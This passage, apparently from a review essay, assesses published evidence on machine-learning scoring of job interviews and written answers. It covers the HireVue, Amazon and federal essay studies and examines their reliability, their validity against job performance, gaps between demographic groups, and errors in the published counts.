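Each competency except communication had its own set of interviews, with between 1,386 and 2,829 answers to four to twelve questions. Because the sets didn't overlap, a strong answer about teamwork couldn't influence how a rater judged the same person's problem solving. Raters also scored every answer for communication, so there were 29,948 answers for training the communication model.

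The thirty raters had little experience judging interviews. HireVue gave them an introductory session of up to two hours, then 60 to 90 minutes of practice for each competency. In each practice session, they typically rated five sample answers and discussed their ratings. At least one man and one woman rated each answer.

| Competency | Agreement with raters | Test-retest reliability | Average correlation with other competencies |
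|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | .65 | .74 | .53 |
| Communication | .66 | .82 | .74 |
| Compassion | .74 | .71 | .56 |
| Composure | .68 | .70 | .61 |
| Coordination of people and resources | .70 | .57 | .59 |
| Dependability | .67 | .65 | .55 |
| Developing others | .65 | too few people | .61 |
| Drive for results | .69 | .80 | .53 |
| Negotiation and persuasion | .58 | too few people | .55 |
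| Problem solving | .65 | .69 | .51 |
| Relationship building | .70 | .75 | .56 |
| Safety and compliance | .70 | .51 | .53 |
| Service orientation | .68 | .67 | .58 |
| Team orientation | .55 | .68 | .48 |
| Willingness to learn | .58 | .69 | .52 |

Agreement with raters averaged .66, compared with the .37 that Hickman and colleagues found for personality. Liff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the rating task. HireVue's raters judged one answer at a time against written examples of behavior, while Hickman's judged a person's character as a whole.

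The .66 applies to questions that were in the models' training data. In an outside audit that HireVue (2021) published, the psychologist Richard Landers considered how well the models would do on new questions. He found that HireVue seemed to apply models built on one set of questions to other questions about the same competency. In the only evidence he cites on this, a model that correlated .60 with raters in one study correlated between .50 and .60 in another. Agreement may therefore fall somewhat on new questions, though HireVue limits the problem by refusing to score questions that clients write for its standard interviews.

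Landers also thought the human raters agreed with one another less than they should. Their reliability ranged from .48 to .72 depending on the competency, where 1 is perfect agreement, while older research on structured interviews had found a typical reliability of .84. He noted that the figures may not be comparable, since HireVue's may apply to single answers and the older ones mostly to whole interviews.

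### Scores on a second interview

Liff and colleagues measured test-retest reliability using applicants who had interviewed twice, either because they reapplied for a job they hadn't got or applied for another one. Across 181,745 pairs of scores, the average correlation was .72. The interviews were about 44 days apart on average, but for most competencies half of the applicants returned within two weeks.

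This is well above Hickman and colleagues' .50 for personality scores and the .26 to .30 for in-person interviews held a year apart. Some of HireVue's applicants probably got the same question again and told the same story, which would raise the figure. The audit reports correlations of .89 for people who repeated an interview on the same day and .74 for those who waited three to six months. Both are above the overall average of .72, so they can't cover the same mix of scores as that average, but they suggest that scores change fairly slowly.

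At a reliability of .72, whether someone near a cutoff passes still depends a lot on luck. With normally distributed scores and a shortlist of the top fifth, a little over 40% of those shortlisted would miss the list if everyone interviewed again.

### Whether the scores measure different qualities

In interviews from 34 organizations, scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average, so five scores give an employer less than five separate pieces of information. The automated communication score correlated .74 with the other scores, and its highest correlation was with composure (.83). Both figures are higher than its correlation with raters' own judgments of communication (.66).

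Unreliable scores make competencies look more distinct than they are. For example, problem solving and dependability correlated .52, and their retest reliabilities were .69 and .65. Dividing .52 by the square root of .69 × .65 gives an estimate of .78 for the correlation between perfectly reliable versions of the two scores. The true correlation may be lower because both scores come from the same sitting, so a bad microphone or a good mood can affect both.

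Liff and colleagues compared how well each model's scores agreed with raters' scores and how strongly they correlated, on average, with the other models' scores. Agreement with raters was significantly higher for 13 of the 15 models, which they treat as initial evidence that the scores are distinct. But agreement with raters compares software and human scores for the same answer, while the correlations between models compare software scores for different answers. A more informative test would have people rate the same answers for several competencies, then check whether the adaptability model, for example, matches ratings of adaptability better than ratings of composure. But HireVue's raters scored each answer for only one competency besides communication.

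The paper gives several reasons for the overlap. The competencies share content by design, since a conscientious person should do well on both dependability and safety. The models also share thousands of word features, and someone who communicates badly gives raters less evidence of their other competencies. Human interviewers' ratings overlap too, and the paper cites a 2004 study in which ratings of the same quality in two interviews correlated less than ratings of different qualities.

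The employer data suggest that the extra scores add little. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* how well each competency predicted performance at two call centers that used five scores. At a sporting goods chain, communication alone correlated .26 with performance, the average of all five scores .23, and adaptability only .06. At a healthcare company, communication correlated .28 and the average .26. These differences between communication and the averages are too small to mean anything, but the averages clearly did no better. The averages also correlated .94 and .95 with communication, so they were almost the same measure.

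An employer couldn't ask just one question instead, because the communication score is an average over all the answers. Communication may also matter more in call centers than in most jobs. Still, an applicant's profile of strengths and weaknesses from such a system deserves less confidence than the overall score.

### Scores and performance at five employers

At each employer, HireVue chose the competencies after a job analysis and scored the answers with its existing models. The table shows the correlation between the average competency score and performance, with 95% intervals calculated from the published correlations and sample sizes.

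| Job | Competencies scored | Design | Performance measure | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call center | Drive for results | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | .27 | .15 to .39 |
| Sporting goods retailer, call center | Five | Predictive | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | .23 | .08 to .37 |
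| Healthcare company, call center | Five | Concurrent | Customer satisfaction surveys | 259 | .26 | .14 to .37 |
| Manufacturer, maintenance | Safety and compliance | Predictive | Supervisor's rating after three months | 292 | .20 | .09 to .31 |
| Insurance customer service, call center | Composure and problem solving | Predictive | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | 180 | .23 | .09 to .36 |

The average, weighted by sample size, is .24 for 1,124 people. To find its interval, first convert the correlation to a scale on which sampling error is close to normal:

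z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = .24, z is .245 and the standard error is .030, so the interval for z runs from .186 to .303. Converting back gives an interval of .18 to .29 for the correlation. Scores and performance were very likely related at these employers.

These results are more convincing than agreement with raters because the employees weren't in the training data and the models weren't trained on performance figures. A model that had only learned to copy irrelevant habits of HireVue's raters would not have predicted insurance sales or customer satisfaction. It also helps that the outcomes were of different kinds. If supervisors and interview raters both liked smooth talkers, that could explain a correlation with supervisors' ratings, but a correlation with revenue is harder to explain that way.

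### How useful a correlation of .24 is

If scores and performance are both normally distributed, the chance that someone with an above-median score is also an above-median performer is:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .24, this is about 58%, compared with 50% if the employer ignored the scores. For the human benchmark of .32, it is 60%.

An employer that hires only from the top fifth by score gains a bit more. About 30% of that group would be in the top fifth of performers, compared with 20% by chance and 34% with a correlation of .32. On average, they would perform about a third of a standard deviation better than applicants in general. This is a worthwhile gain for a company that hires thousands of people a year, but the score is a weak predictor of any one applicant's performance. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance (.24 squared), and many low scorers would have done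 well.

### Whether people would have predicted performance better

Liff and colleagues describe HireVue's average validity of .24 as lower than the .32 for human structured interviews but in a comparable range. The interval around HireVue's average has an upper limit of .29, but it accounts only for chance differences in which employees were studied, not for differences between employers. Before correction, the validity of human structured interviews varies between settings with a standard deviation of roughly .14. If HireVue's varies as much, the interval for its average across employers in general would run from about .10 to .38. That range includes .32, so five employers are too few to tell whether the software does worse than human interviewers.

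Range restriction may also have lowered the correlations in the four predictive studies. If an employer had hired only the top half of applicants by score, an observed correlation of .24 would imply a correlation of about .38 among all applicants. Liff and colleagues didn't know how the employers had combined the scores with other information, so they made no correction and call their estimate conservative. Range restriction affects the human benchmark less.

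The authors acknowledge that nobody rated the employer interviews by hand. Trained raters might have predicted performance from the same answers with a validity of .24 or .40. The benchmark of .32 comes from interviews for other jobs, with other questions, and most of those interviewers could ask follow-ups or at least see the person. The authors recommend having raters who don't know the software's scores judge the same interviews. They also propose randomly assigning candidates to live or recorded interviews, since people may reveal more to an interviewer who can prompt them.

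Four of the five employers' samples came from call centers, where much of the work, like the interview, involves speaking clearly to strangers. The fifth sample, of maintenance workers, had the lowest correlation (.20). That difference could easily be due to chance, but one sample is weak evidence for jobs that involve little talking, and there is no evidence for managers or professionals.

### The vendor's role

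Four of the paper's five authors worked for HireVue, which controlled the data and had an interest in the result. The fifth was at Utah State University. Outside researchers can request anonymized features, demographic data and performance figures, so they could recheck the correlations, but they can't rescore the interviews because the recordings, transcripts and full list of questions are proprietary. The authors didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

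The paper doesn't explain why it uses these five employers. The correlations at these employers are unusually close together for such small samples. Even if the true correlation were identical at all five, chance would produce results this similar only about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence of selective reporting and could easily be luck, but it would help to know how many other employers had tested the same models.

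HireVue had previously advertised much higher figures. The audit quotes a company claim of 20 studies with 83,569 people and an average correlation of .47. Landers objected that HireVue had labeled the outcomes only in general terms such as "job performance" or "turnover". The company's 2021 white paper by Leutner and colleagues lists six studies, with correlations from .25 to .49. Their weighted average is also .47, but it falls to .34 without the 53,194 flight attendant applicants, for whom the outcome was the airline's hiring decision.

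Those six correlations came from HireVue's custom models, so the .24 is a better estimate for an employer buying the standard scores.

Landers also describes a before-and-after comparison at a cosmetics retailer. Employees hired after the company adopted HireVue's product sold more than earlier employees, by 0.18 standard deviations in average sale value and 0.24 in units. But the later group worked in 2019 and the earlier group in 2017, and the study didn't account for anything else that had changed. Landers points out that a stronger economy could have raised sales.

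### Gender and race gaps in the training data

HireVue trained its models with a penalty on score differences between groups, which a later section explains. The score gaps in the training data therefore measure how well the penalty worked, not how large the gaps would be without it. Landers made the same point about HireVue's earlier models, writing that similar pass rates across groups were unsurprising given the company's "quite literal removal of adverse impact".

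The table summarizes the gaps across the fifteen competencies. The averages are simple means of the published values.

| Group | Raters: range of d | Raters: average | Models: range of d | Models: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.13 to 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hispanic | −0.19 to 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Asian | −0.22 to 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.13 to 0.06 | −0.04 |
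| Women | −0.15 to 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.02 |

All of the models' gaps were small, between −0.14 and 0.06. Liff and colleagues say they were comparable to or smaller than the raters' gaps for every competency, which isn't quite right for Black applicants. On composure, raters scored Black applicants slightly higher than White applicants (0.05), while the model scored them lower (−0.13). On willingness to learn, raters scored them 0.17 higher and the model scored them 0.06 lower. Fourteen of the fifteen models scored Black applicants lower than White applicants, though mostly by very little.

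The models may not have caused the change in the gaps, because the raters' gaps and the models' gaps come from different samples. For dependability, the raters' gaps by race cover 2,317 applicants and the model's cover 82,390, about three times as many as the training sample is supposed to contain, so HireVue must have scored many interviews that nobody rated. To find out whether the software widened or narrowed a gap, the researchers would have to compare ratings and scores for the same answers.

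### How errors in recorded race shrink the gaps

The archive didn't include applicants' self-reported race, so HireVue used software to infer it from video stills. An earlier study had found the software 87% accurate for race and 99% for gender. The software put everyone into one of four racial groups and couldn't record anyone as multiracial.

Mislabeling mixes the groups and makes the gap between them look smaller. Suppose 1,000 people in group A average 3.20 on an interview and 1,000 in group B average 3.00, a true gap of 0.20. The software mislabels 13% of each group, and the errors have nothing to do with the scores. The people labeled A are then 870 from A and 130 from B:

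average of those labeled A = .87 × 3.20 + .13 × 3.00 = 3.174

average of those labeled B = .87 × 3.00 + .13 × 3.20 = 3.026

The measured gap is 0.148, or 74% of the true one. In general, with two equal groups and an error rate e in both:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If one group is twice as large as the other, as White applicants were compared with Black applicants here, the measured gap falls to 70% of the true gap. The smaller group is more contaminated because the 13% of the larger group misclassified into it make up a larger share of its members.

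Correcting for random labeling errors, which shrink gaps to 74% of their true size, would change the largest racial gap in the training data from −0.14 to −0.19 and the composure gap for Black applicants from −0.13 to −0.18. The average Black–White gap would still be less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so these errors can't be hiding a large average difference. The same errors would shrink the Black–White gap of −0.23 in human structured interviews to about −0.17.

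The calculation is only a rough guide, because the software sorted people into four groups and may have identified some groups less accurately than others. It is also wrong if the people the software mislabeled tend to speak differently from the rest of their group. In that case, the penalty would have been reducing differences between incorrectly sorted groups. By contrast, gender labels that are 99% accurate shrink a gap by only about 2%.

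### Gaps among the employers' applicants

Applicants to the five employers weren't in the training data, so they offer a better test of whether the penalty's effect holds for new applicants. Four of the employers had self-reported gender and race for their applicants, but the fifth, the healthcare company, had no demographic data.

| Applicants | Women | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
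| Health insurance sales | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | not reported |
| Sporting goods retailer | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.06 | not reported |
| Maintenance | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.14 | not reported |
| Insurance customer service | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

The gaps ranged from −0.20 to 0.10, slightly wider than in the training data. The paper reports that the confidence intervals included zero in twelve of fourteen comparisons, but its table shows this for only nine. Three of the five exceptions are women's lower scores at the call centers, where the gap averaged about −0.10. Women had scored slightly above men in the training data, so the penalty didn't prevent a small gap in the other direction at these employers. The women and men who apply for call center work may differ in ways the training sample didn't reflect.

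In the remaining exceptions, Black applicants scored higher than White applicants for insurance customer service and lower for maintenance. The maintenance gap of −0.20 is nearly as large as the human benchmark of −0.23. It would fail the four-fifths rule if a fifth of White applicants passed, because the ratio would be .74. At the cutoff in HireVue's technical report, which about two-thirds of people pass according to the audit, the ratio would be about .89, which meets the rule. Landers recommended checking adverse impact separately for each client's applicants, and the differences between these employers support that.

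Liff and colleagues conclude that the models are "consistent and fair" in scoring different groups. Small average gaps don't establish this, and the paper doesn't test for predictive bias, which would mean checking whether the same score corresponded to the same job performance in each group. With a few hundred employees at each company, such a test would have detected only a large difference.

### Errors in the published counts

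Some of the demographic figures for the maintenance applicants can't be right. In the manuscript's tables, the numbers by gender add up to 4,040 people, but those by race add up to 12,389. The excess comes from 8,567 applicants listed as belonging to two or more races.

The confidence intervals help to identify the mistake. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ and a small gap, the margin of error for d is about:

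1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 1,406 White and 8,567 multiracial applicants, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 0.06. The table's interval runs from −0.22 to 0.19, a margin of about 0.20, which fits roughly 100 multiracial applicants. That count would also bring the total by race to about 3,900, close to the total by gender. The counts of Black and Hispanic applicants match their intervals, so the gap of −0.20 for Black applicants seems unaffected by this discrepancy.

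Liff and colleagues used the wrong count to calculate the average gap across all the employers' comparisons, which they report as −0.04. They weighted the average by group size, so the 8,567 people supply nearly a quarter of the weight. Using 100 instead of 8,567 changes the average to −0.05.

The training data contain a similar error. The raters' gender gap for team orientation is listed as covering 3,324 people, but raters scored only 1,903 answers for it. The numbers of men and women, the gap and its interval are identical to those for the model's scores on developing others, so someone probably copied the wrong row. Neither error changes the overall pattern, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on any single figure in these tables.

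### The case for using the scores

Liff and colleagues argue that banning such tools would be premature, since the tools may produce smaller group differences than human raters do. They also cite the cost of human rating, which would take about 12,500 hours a year for an employer with 25,000 applicants, at 30 minutes per interview. They expect accuracy to improve as language technology improves, and describe the present results as a lower limit. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so there is certainly room for better language models, but closer agreement with raters wouldn't guarantee better predictions of performance.

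The paper suggests automated interviews as an alternative to early steps such as a recruiter's phone call, a more realistic comparison than a panel of trained interviewers. If a phone call predicts job performance about as well as other unstructured interviews (.13 before correction), a score that correlates .24 with performance would be an improvement. The study didn't include phone screening, though, so an employer would have to test that itself.

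## Other employers' studies: recorded simulations and written answers

HireVue's study did not show whether trained raters would have predicted performance better than the software did from the same answers. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study at Amazon, Liu, McNeney and colleagues had people and software score the same recordings, then checked both sets of scores against managers' ratings of the speakers' work.

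### Amazon's recorded simulation

The recordings came from a work simulation rather than an interview, but the task resembles a set of situational interview questions. Amazon invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates it had already hired into US professional jobs, such as software engineer and product manager, and 3,174 took part. They worked through five linked scenarios involving colleagues and recorded a spoken answer to each, averaging 43 seconds per answer. They could record each answer up to three times. Their only reward was an icon on their internal company profile.

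Forty raters with graduate training in work psychology spent four weeks practicing and comparing their ratings. Up to six of them then listened to each person's answers and rated decision making and six interpersonal skills. Amazon's speech recognition service transcribed the answers, and the team trained BERT to predict the average ratings from the transcripts. Of the 1,709 people who had at least five raters, the team used 70% for training, 15% for choosing between models and 15% for a final check.

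In that final check, the software's scores correlated .66 to .74 with the average ratings, depending on the skill. The raters agreed poorly, and a single rater's scores had a reliability of only .21 to .29. Another rater's scores would correlate about .43 with the average of six raters, so the software matched the panel much better than another person would have.

Liu and colleagues give the average ratings a reliability of .91 to .94, which seems too high. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the reliability r of a single rater:

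reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With a correlation of .27 between raters, the average of six ratings has a reliability of .69. Reaching .94 takes about forty raters, so the published figures seem to describe an average over the whole pool, although no more than six raters scored any one person. The ratings were therefore noisier than the paper implies, and that noise lowers their correlation with both job performance and the software's scores.

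### Predicting managers' ratings

The team had managers' ratings for 290 of the people kept out of the training data. The managers rated overall performance and, separately, the interpersonal and decision-making parts of the job.

| Score | Overall performance, raters | Overall performance, software | Interpersonal and decision-making, raters | Interpersonal and decision-making, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
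| Average of all seven skills | .13 | .12 | .14 | .15 |
| Oral communication | .16 | .17 | .17 | .21 |
| Decision making | .10 | .10 | .11 | .13 |

The software predicted performance about as well as the raters did, but both predictions were weak. The software's validity was .12, with a 95% interval from about 0 to .23. The top of that interval is just below HireVue's average of .24 and well below the human benchmark of .32. Since the raters' scores predicted performance no better, the weak result probably reflects the simulation or the sample more than the software. But the difference between raters and software has a margin of error of about .07, so either could have a modest advantage.

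Answer length didn't predict performance (−.01), so the software's scores must have reflected something more useful than how much people talked.

Everyone in the sample had already passed Amazon's tests and structured interviews, which probably removed many people with weak interpersonal skills. Liu and colleagues correct for this range restriction and for unreliable manager ratings, which raises the software's correlation from .12 to .23 and the raters' from .13 to .25. Correcting for unreliability alone raises the software's correlation to .17 (.12/√.52), and correcting for range restriction adds the rest. The size of the range restriction correction is uncertain. For the interpersonal and decision-making ratings, the two corrections together raise the software's correlation only from .15 to .21, the same increase as correcting for unreliability alone.

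An employer that already uses other tests also needs to know how much the simulation adds to them. For 135 people in one job, Amazon's existing assessments explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and adding the software's score more than doubled this, to 5.2%. With so few people, the estimated gain of 2.8 percentage points is imprecise, and the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 11 points.

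### Group differences at Amazon

The table shows gaps in the overall score relative to White employees for race and to men for gender. It includes people whose ratings were used to train the software, so the two columns may match more closely than they would for new applicants.

| Group | People | Raters (d) | Software (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1,047 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Asian, lived mostly outside English-speaking countries | not reported | −0.56 | −0.68 |
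| Asian, lived mostly in English-speaking countries | not reported | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Black | 29 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Hispanic | 52 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Two or more races | 43 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Women | 401 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Two of these gaps would matter a great deal in hiring. If a fifth of White employees passed the cutoff, Asian employees would pass at 51% of the White rate with the raters' scores and 45% with the software's. If a fifth of women passed, men would pass at 57% of the women's rate with the software's scores. There were only 29 Black employees, too few to conclude much from their figures.

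Asian employees averaged 0.20 points below White employees in the raters' scores and 0.18 points below in the software's. But the software's gap was larger in standard deviations because its scores varied less.

The speech recognition software's word error rate was 11% for American-accented English, 18% for Indian-accented English and 21% for Chinese-accented English. But transcription errors can't explain most of the score gap, because the raters, who heard the recordings, also scored Asian employees from non-English-speaking countries 0.56 standard deviations lower. The gap was 0.68 in the software's scores, and the narrower spread of those scores could account for the whole increase.

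Some of the gap may reflect how easily people could explain themselves in English, which matters in a job that involves persuading colleagues. Some may come from raters who marked people down for their accents. Liu and colleagues trained their raters not to do this but had no way to confirm that the training worked. The team also averaged scores from two models, one of which was trained with a penalty on group differences, so a model trained on the ratings alone might show slightly larger gaps.

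### Why the test for predictive bias says little

Liu and colleagues looked for predictive bias with Cleary's regression test and found no significant differences between groups in the slope or height of the regression line. They conclude that the scores show no predictive bias, but they also report the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a small effect, the power was .41 for the Asian–White comparison, .15 for Hispanic employees and .14 for Black employees, so the test would miss a small bias against Black employees 86% of the time.

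Such a result should change anyone's mind only a little, because it is also likely when there is a small bias. The test finds nothing 95% of the time if there is no bias, since the usual threshold allows 5% false alarms, and 86% of the time if there is a small bias. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore put the chance of no bias at about 52% (.95/[.95 + .86]). The same calculation gives 62% for the Asian–White comparison.

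The comparison between Black and White employees covered 70 people. The study scored only 29 Black employees and kept 30% of its data for testing, so probably fewer than ten of the 70 were Black.

### Managers' written emails

*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023), a joint article by several research teams, also includes Amazon's study. Two of its other studies compare written answers with job performance, and their results differ sharply.

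The more favorable study used an online assessment center, a set of exercises that imitates a manager's work. Participants replied by email to problems such as an irritable employee who kept arriving late. The developers trained three kinds of model on assessors' ratings of 2,522 managers and applicants, then tested them on another 630. A BERT model's scores agreed best with the assessors' ratings (.69 on average), followed by a bag-of-words model (.65) and a version that kept only sentences containing words relevant to the skill (.62).

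A separate group of 156 managers at four US companies had performance ratings from their supervisors.

| Skill | Assessors | Bag of words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | .16 | .25 | .27 |
| Influence | .19 | .22 | .24 |

In this study, the software predicted performance better than the assessors whose scores it was trained on. Once the regression included the BERT score, the assessors' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

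The model may have predicted performance better than the assessors did only because it didn't reproduce individual assessors' random errors. Each exercise score came from one assessor, with a reliability of about .51. Without those errors, the assessors' scores would correlate with performance at about .22 for coaching (.16/√.51) and .27 for influence (.19/√.51), close to BERT's correlations. With 156 people, the 95% confidence interval for BERT's .27 runs from .12 to .41.

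The software's scores were also more stable over time. Among 164 people who took the assessment twice, on average more than two years apart, BERT's scores on the two occasions correlated .62 and the assessors' .32. Some of the difference arose because different assessors scored each occasion. It may also be that people who write long emails keep doing so, since length correlated .74 with BERT's scores but .50 with the assessors'. Koenig and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a long reply usually covers more of what the exercise asks for, but the software seems to give length more weight than the assessors did.

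### Manager applicants' written answers

In the less favorable study, real applicants for manager jobs at one large employer typed answers to three questions, about rivalry between managers, hiring and retention problems, and how to motivate a team. Trained raters scored 500 to 1,000 answers for each of ten competencies, and a RoBERTa model learned to reproduce the scores. The developers kept the five competencies that came up often enough in the answers and that the model scored accurately.

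They then compared the model's scores with supervisors' later ratings of 260 people the employer had hired. The score differences between groups in the table are based on more than 11,000 applicants.

| Competency | Agreement with raters | Correlation with performance | Women (d) | Black (d) | Hispanic (d) | Asian (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and communication | .81 | .00 | 0.07 | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
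| Collaboration | .77 | .05 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Embracing competition | .85 | .03 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Fostering internal talent | .77 | .05 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Creative recruitment | .78 | .00 | 0.04 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.38 |
| Score used in hiring | not reported | .07 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The model agreed with its raters more closely than HireVue's or Amazon's models did, but its scores barely predicted job performance, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is the clearest published example of why measuring a model's agreement with raters can't replace comparing its scores with job performance.

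The score used in hiring averages the scores for collaboration and fostering internal talent. The employer chose those two partly because they correlated best with performance in these same data, so the hiring score's correlation of .07 with performance is probably slightly too high. Its 95% interval runs from −.05 to .19. Selection may have lowered the correlation, but a standard correction for that and for unreliable supervisor ratings raises it only to .11.

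Koenig and colleagues argue that even a small correlation can benefit an employer this large. They point out that the share of people whom supervisors rated above average was 3.5 to 12.1 percentage points higher in the top-scoring half than in the bottom half, depending on the aspect of performance. With about 130 people in each half, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 12 points.

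Nobody compared the human ratings with performance, so it isn't clear whether the software or the questions were at fault. Amazon's results suggest the questions are the more likely cause. A manager may know how to answer a question about rivalry well but not manage that way.

Two of the competencies, "influence and communication" and "creative recruitment", would have done harm in hiring. They had the largest Black–White gaps, both wider than the 0.23 for human structured interviews, and neither correlated with performance. The influence score also correlated .61 with the number of words in the answer. The employer left both competencies out, but a company that had checked only agreement with raters would have had no reason to exclude them.

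The score the employer did use had little effect on who passed, because it made up only about 10% of the total assessment. At the strictest cutoff tested, the ratio of Black to White pass rates was .75 with the written answers and .76 without them. It fell to .67 when the developers gave that 10% to cognitive tests instead. The written answers therefore produced less adverse impact than additional cognitive testing did, though this comparison doesn't account for any validity the employer would give up by choosing them.

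### Scoring new questions

Employers change their questions to stop applicants from sharing them. Landers had little evidence on how well HireVue's models would handle new questions, but Koenig and colleagues tested this for similar models in another study in their article. They used 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organizations. All seven questions, four from simulations and three from recorded interviews, were meant to assess whether someone provides exceptional service.

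The scores from a RoBERTa model trained and tested on the same question had an average correlation of .75 with experts' ratings. When the model was trained on other questions of the same type and tested on a new one, the average correlation fell to .47. The table shows the results for the three interview questions. The results in the last two columns are each based on 800 training answers.

| Interview question | Trained on the same question | Trained only on the other two | A third of training answers from the same question |
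|---|---|---|---|
| First | .68 | .16 | .61 |
| Second | .74 | .51 | .61 |
| Third | .63 | .53 | .59 |

For the first question, the model trained on the other two was almost useless, and using all the training answers made it worse (.04). Including 267 answers to the question itself fixed most of the problem. Experts had judged in advance how similar the questions were. Their judgments correctly identified the simulation question that would transfer worst, but the researchers didn't anticipate the failure on the interview question.

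The competency label alone therefore doesn't show that a model will work on a new question. An employer should ask the vendor for agreement figures on the exact questions it plans to use. The study didn't examine job performance or group differences.

A few hundred rated answers may be enough to train a scoring model. Koenig and colleagues cite Thompson and colleagues (2023), who trained and tested language models on answers to the same question. Agreement with experts was about .84 with 800 training answers and .80 with 200, while an older type of neural network lost more accuracy when trained on fewer answers. These figures, too, measure only agreement with raters.

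### Essays by 41,429 federal applicants

In *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (2016), Campion, Campion and colleagues tested scoring software on 41,429 people who had applied to a large US federal employer over six years. Each applicant wrote six accounts of about 200 words, each describing an accomplishment that showed a skill such as leadership or critical thinking. Three raters scored each applicant.

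The software extracted common words and phrases, and a researcher spent more than 200 hours grouping synonyms and refining categories. For applicants outside the training data, the software's scores for each skill correlated .59 to .65 with the sum of the three raters' scores, and the total correlated .68. But both the software and the raters also had the applicants' test scores, education and work history. Scores from the essays alone correlated about .5 with the ratings.

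Campion and colleagues report essentially no differences by race or gender in either the raters' or the software's scores. For the leadership score, the racial gaps ranged from −0.03 to 0.06 and the gender gap was 0.08. They do not publish a full table, citing a confidentiality agreement with the employer. These applicants had already passed a round of employment tests, which would tend to make the groups more alike than they are among applicants in general.

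The study didn't measure job performance, but some applicants went on to a later stage with an interview, a group discussion and a management exercise. The software's total score correlated .25 with results at that stage, compared with .13 for the raters' total. The software may have done better because it gave more weight to the earlier test scores, rather than because it scored the essays better.

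The researchers also read the leadership essays on which the software and raters disagreed most. The software had overrated people who used the right vocabulary but gave poor examples, listed past jobs, or appeared to exaggerate. High average agreement can hide errors like these, though newer language models may make fewer of them because they take more account of context.

### Faces and voices from several countries

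*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* is the main vendor study of the opposite approach, which scores how people look and sound and ignores what they say. Three employees of Aspiring Minds collected 5,845 short videos from 810 job seekers. About half were in India, and most of the rest were in the UK and the US. At least five raters from a racially mixed pool of 31 scored each video for positive emotion, confidence, engagement and calmness. The researchers dropped calmness because it correlated .90 with confidence.

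One model used facial movements that experts had linked to each quality, along with features of the voice. The other, a deep learning model, could use any pattern in the face. Agreement with raters was .65 to .68 for the better model on each quality, and was about the same in India as in the US and UK. So software can reproduce people's impressions of a face and voice fairly well.

The fairness tests checked whether the models scored any group higher or lower than the raters did. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.11 points, for engagement, or 18% of a standard deviation, which is small by the paper's 20% threshold. It might not be small in hiring, where a gap of 0.15 standard deviations is enough to fail the four-fifths rule when a fifth of the reference group passes. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 61 Black and 71 Asian job seekers outside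 the Indian sample, the study could easily have missed a real one.

The paper also reports that pass rates for all groups were within 20% of each other when the lowest-scoring third failed. This cutoff is lenient, and when two-thirds of the reference group pass, a score gap of up to about 0.35 standard deviations still satisfies the four-fifths rule.

To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers compared them with hiring decisions or hireability ratings at three companies in India and China that were recruiting product engineers. The three scores together correlated .29 to .56 with these outcomes. But like HireVue's result for flight attendants, these correlations don't show that the people the software favored did better work. The researchers left job performance to future studies. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the videos as proprietary,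 so outsiders can't easily test whether the scores predict job performance.

### What a 2025 review makes of the evidence

In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016 and is more positive than the results above suggest. Campion, who co-authored the federal essay study, concludes that machine learning predicts job performance at least as well as existing hiring procedures and doesn't increase adverse impact.

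The table sets out the evidence on open-ended answers from this section, before any correction.

| Sample | People | Software | Human raters, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, spoken simulation | 290 | .12 | .13 |
| Managers' emails, average of two skills | 156 | .26 | .18 |
| Manager applicants, written answers | 260 | .07 | not tested |

The software's average correlation, weighted by sample size, is about .13, roughly half of HireVue's .24. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the average is only a rough guide. Two of the samples were people already in their jobs, which may have lowered the correlations. The results support the claim that software predicts performance about as well as people who score the same answers, and sometimes better, but still not the broader claim that it matches the best existing procedures.

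Software applies the same weights to everyone, which partly supports Campion's further claim that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". But Amazon's software still closely reproduced the group gaps in its raters' scores, whatever caused those gaps.

All three comparisons with performance used models fitted to human ratings, and the language models involved date from 2018 and 2019. A current language model would probably understand the answers better but might weigh them differently than trained raters do, so these correlations may not hold for its scores.

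### Answers written with AI help

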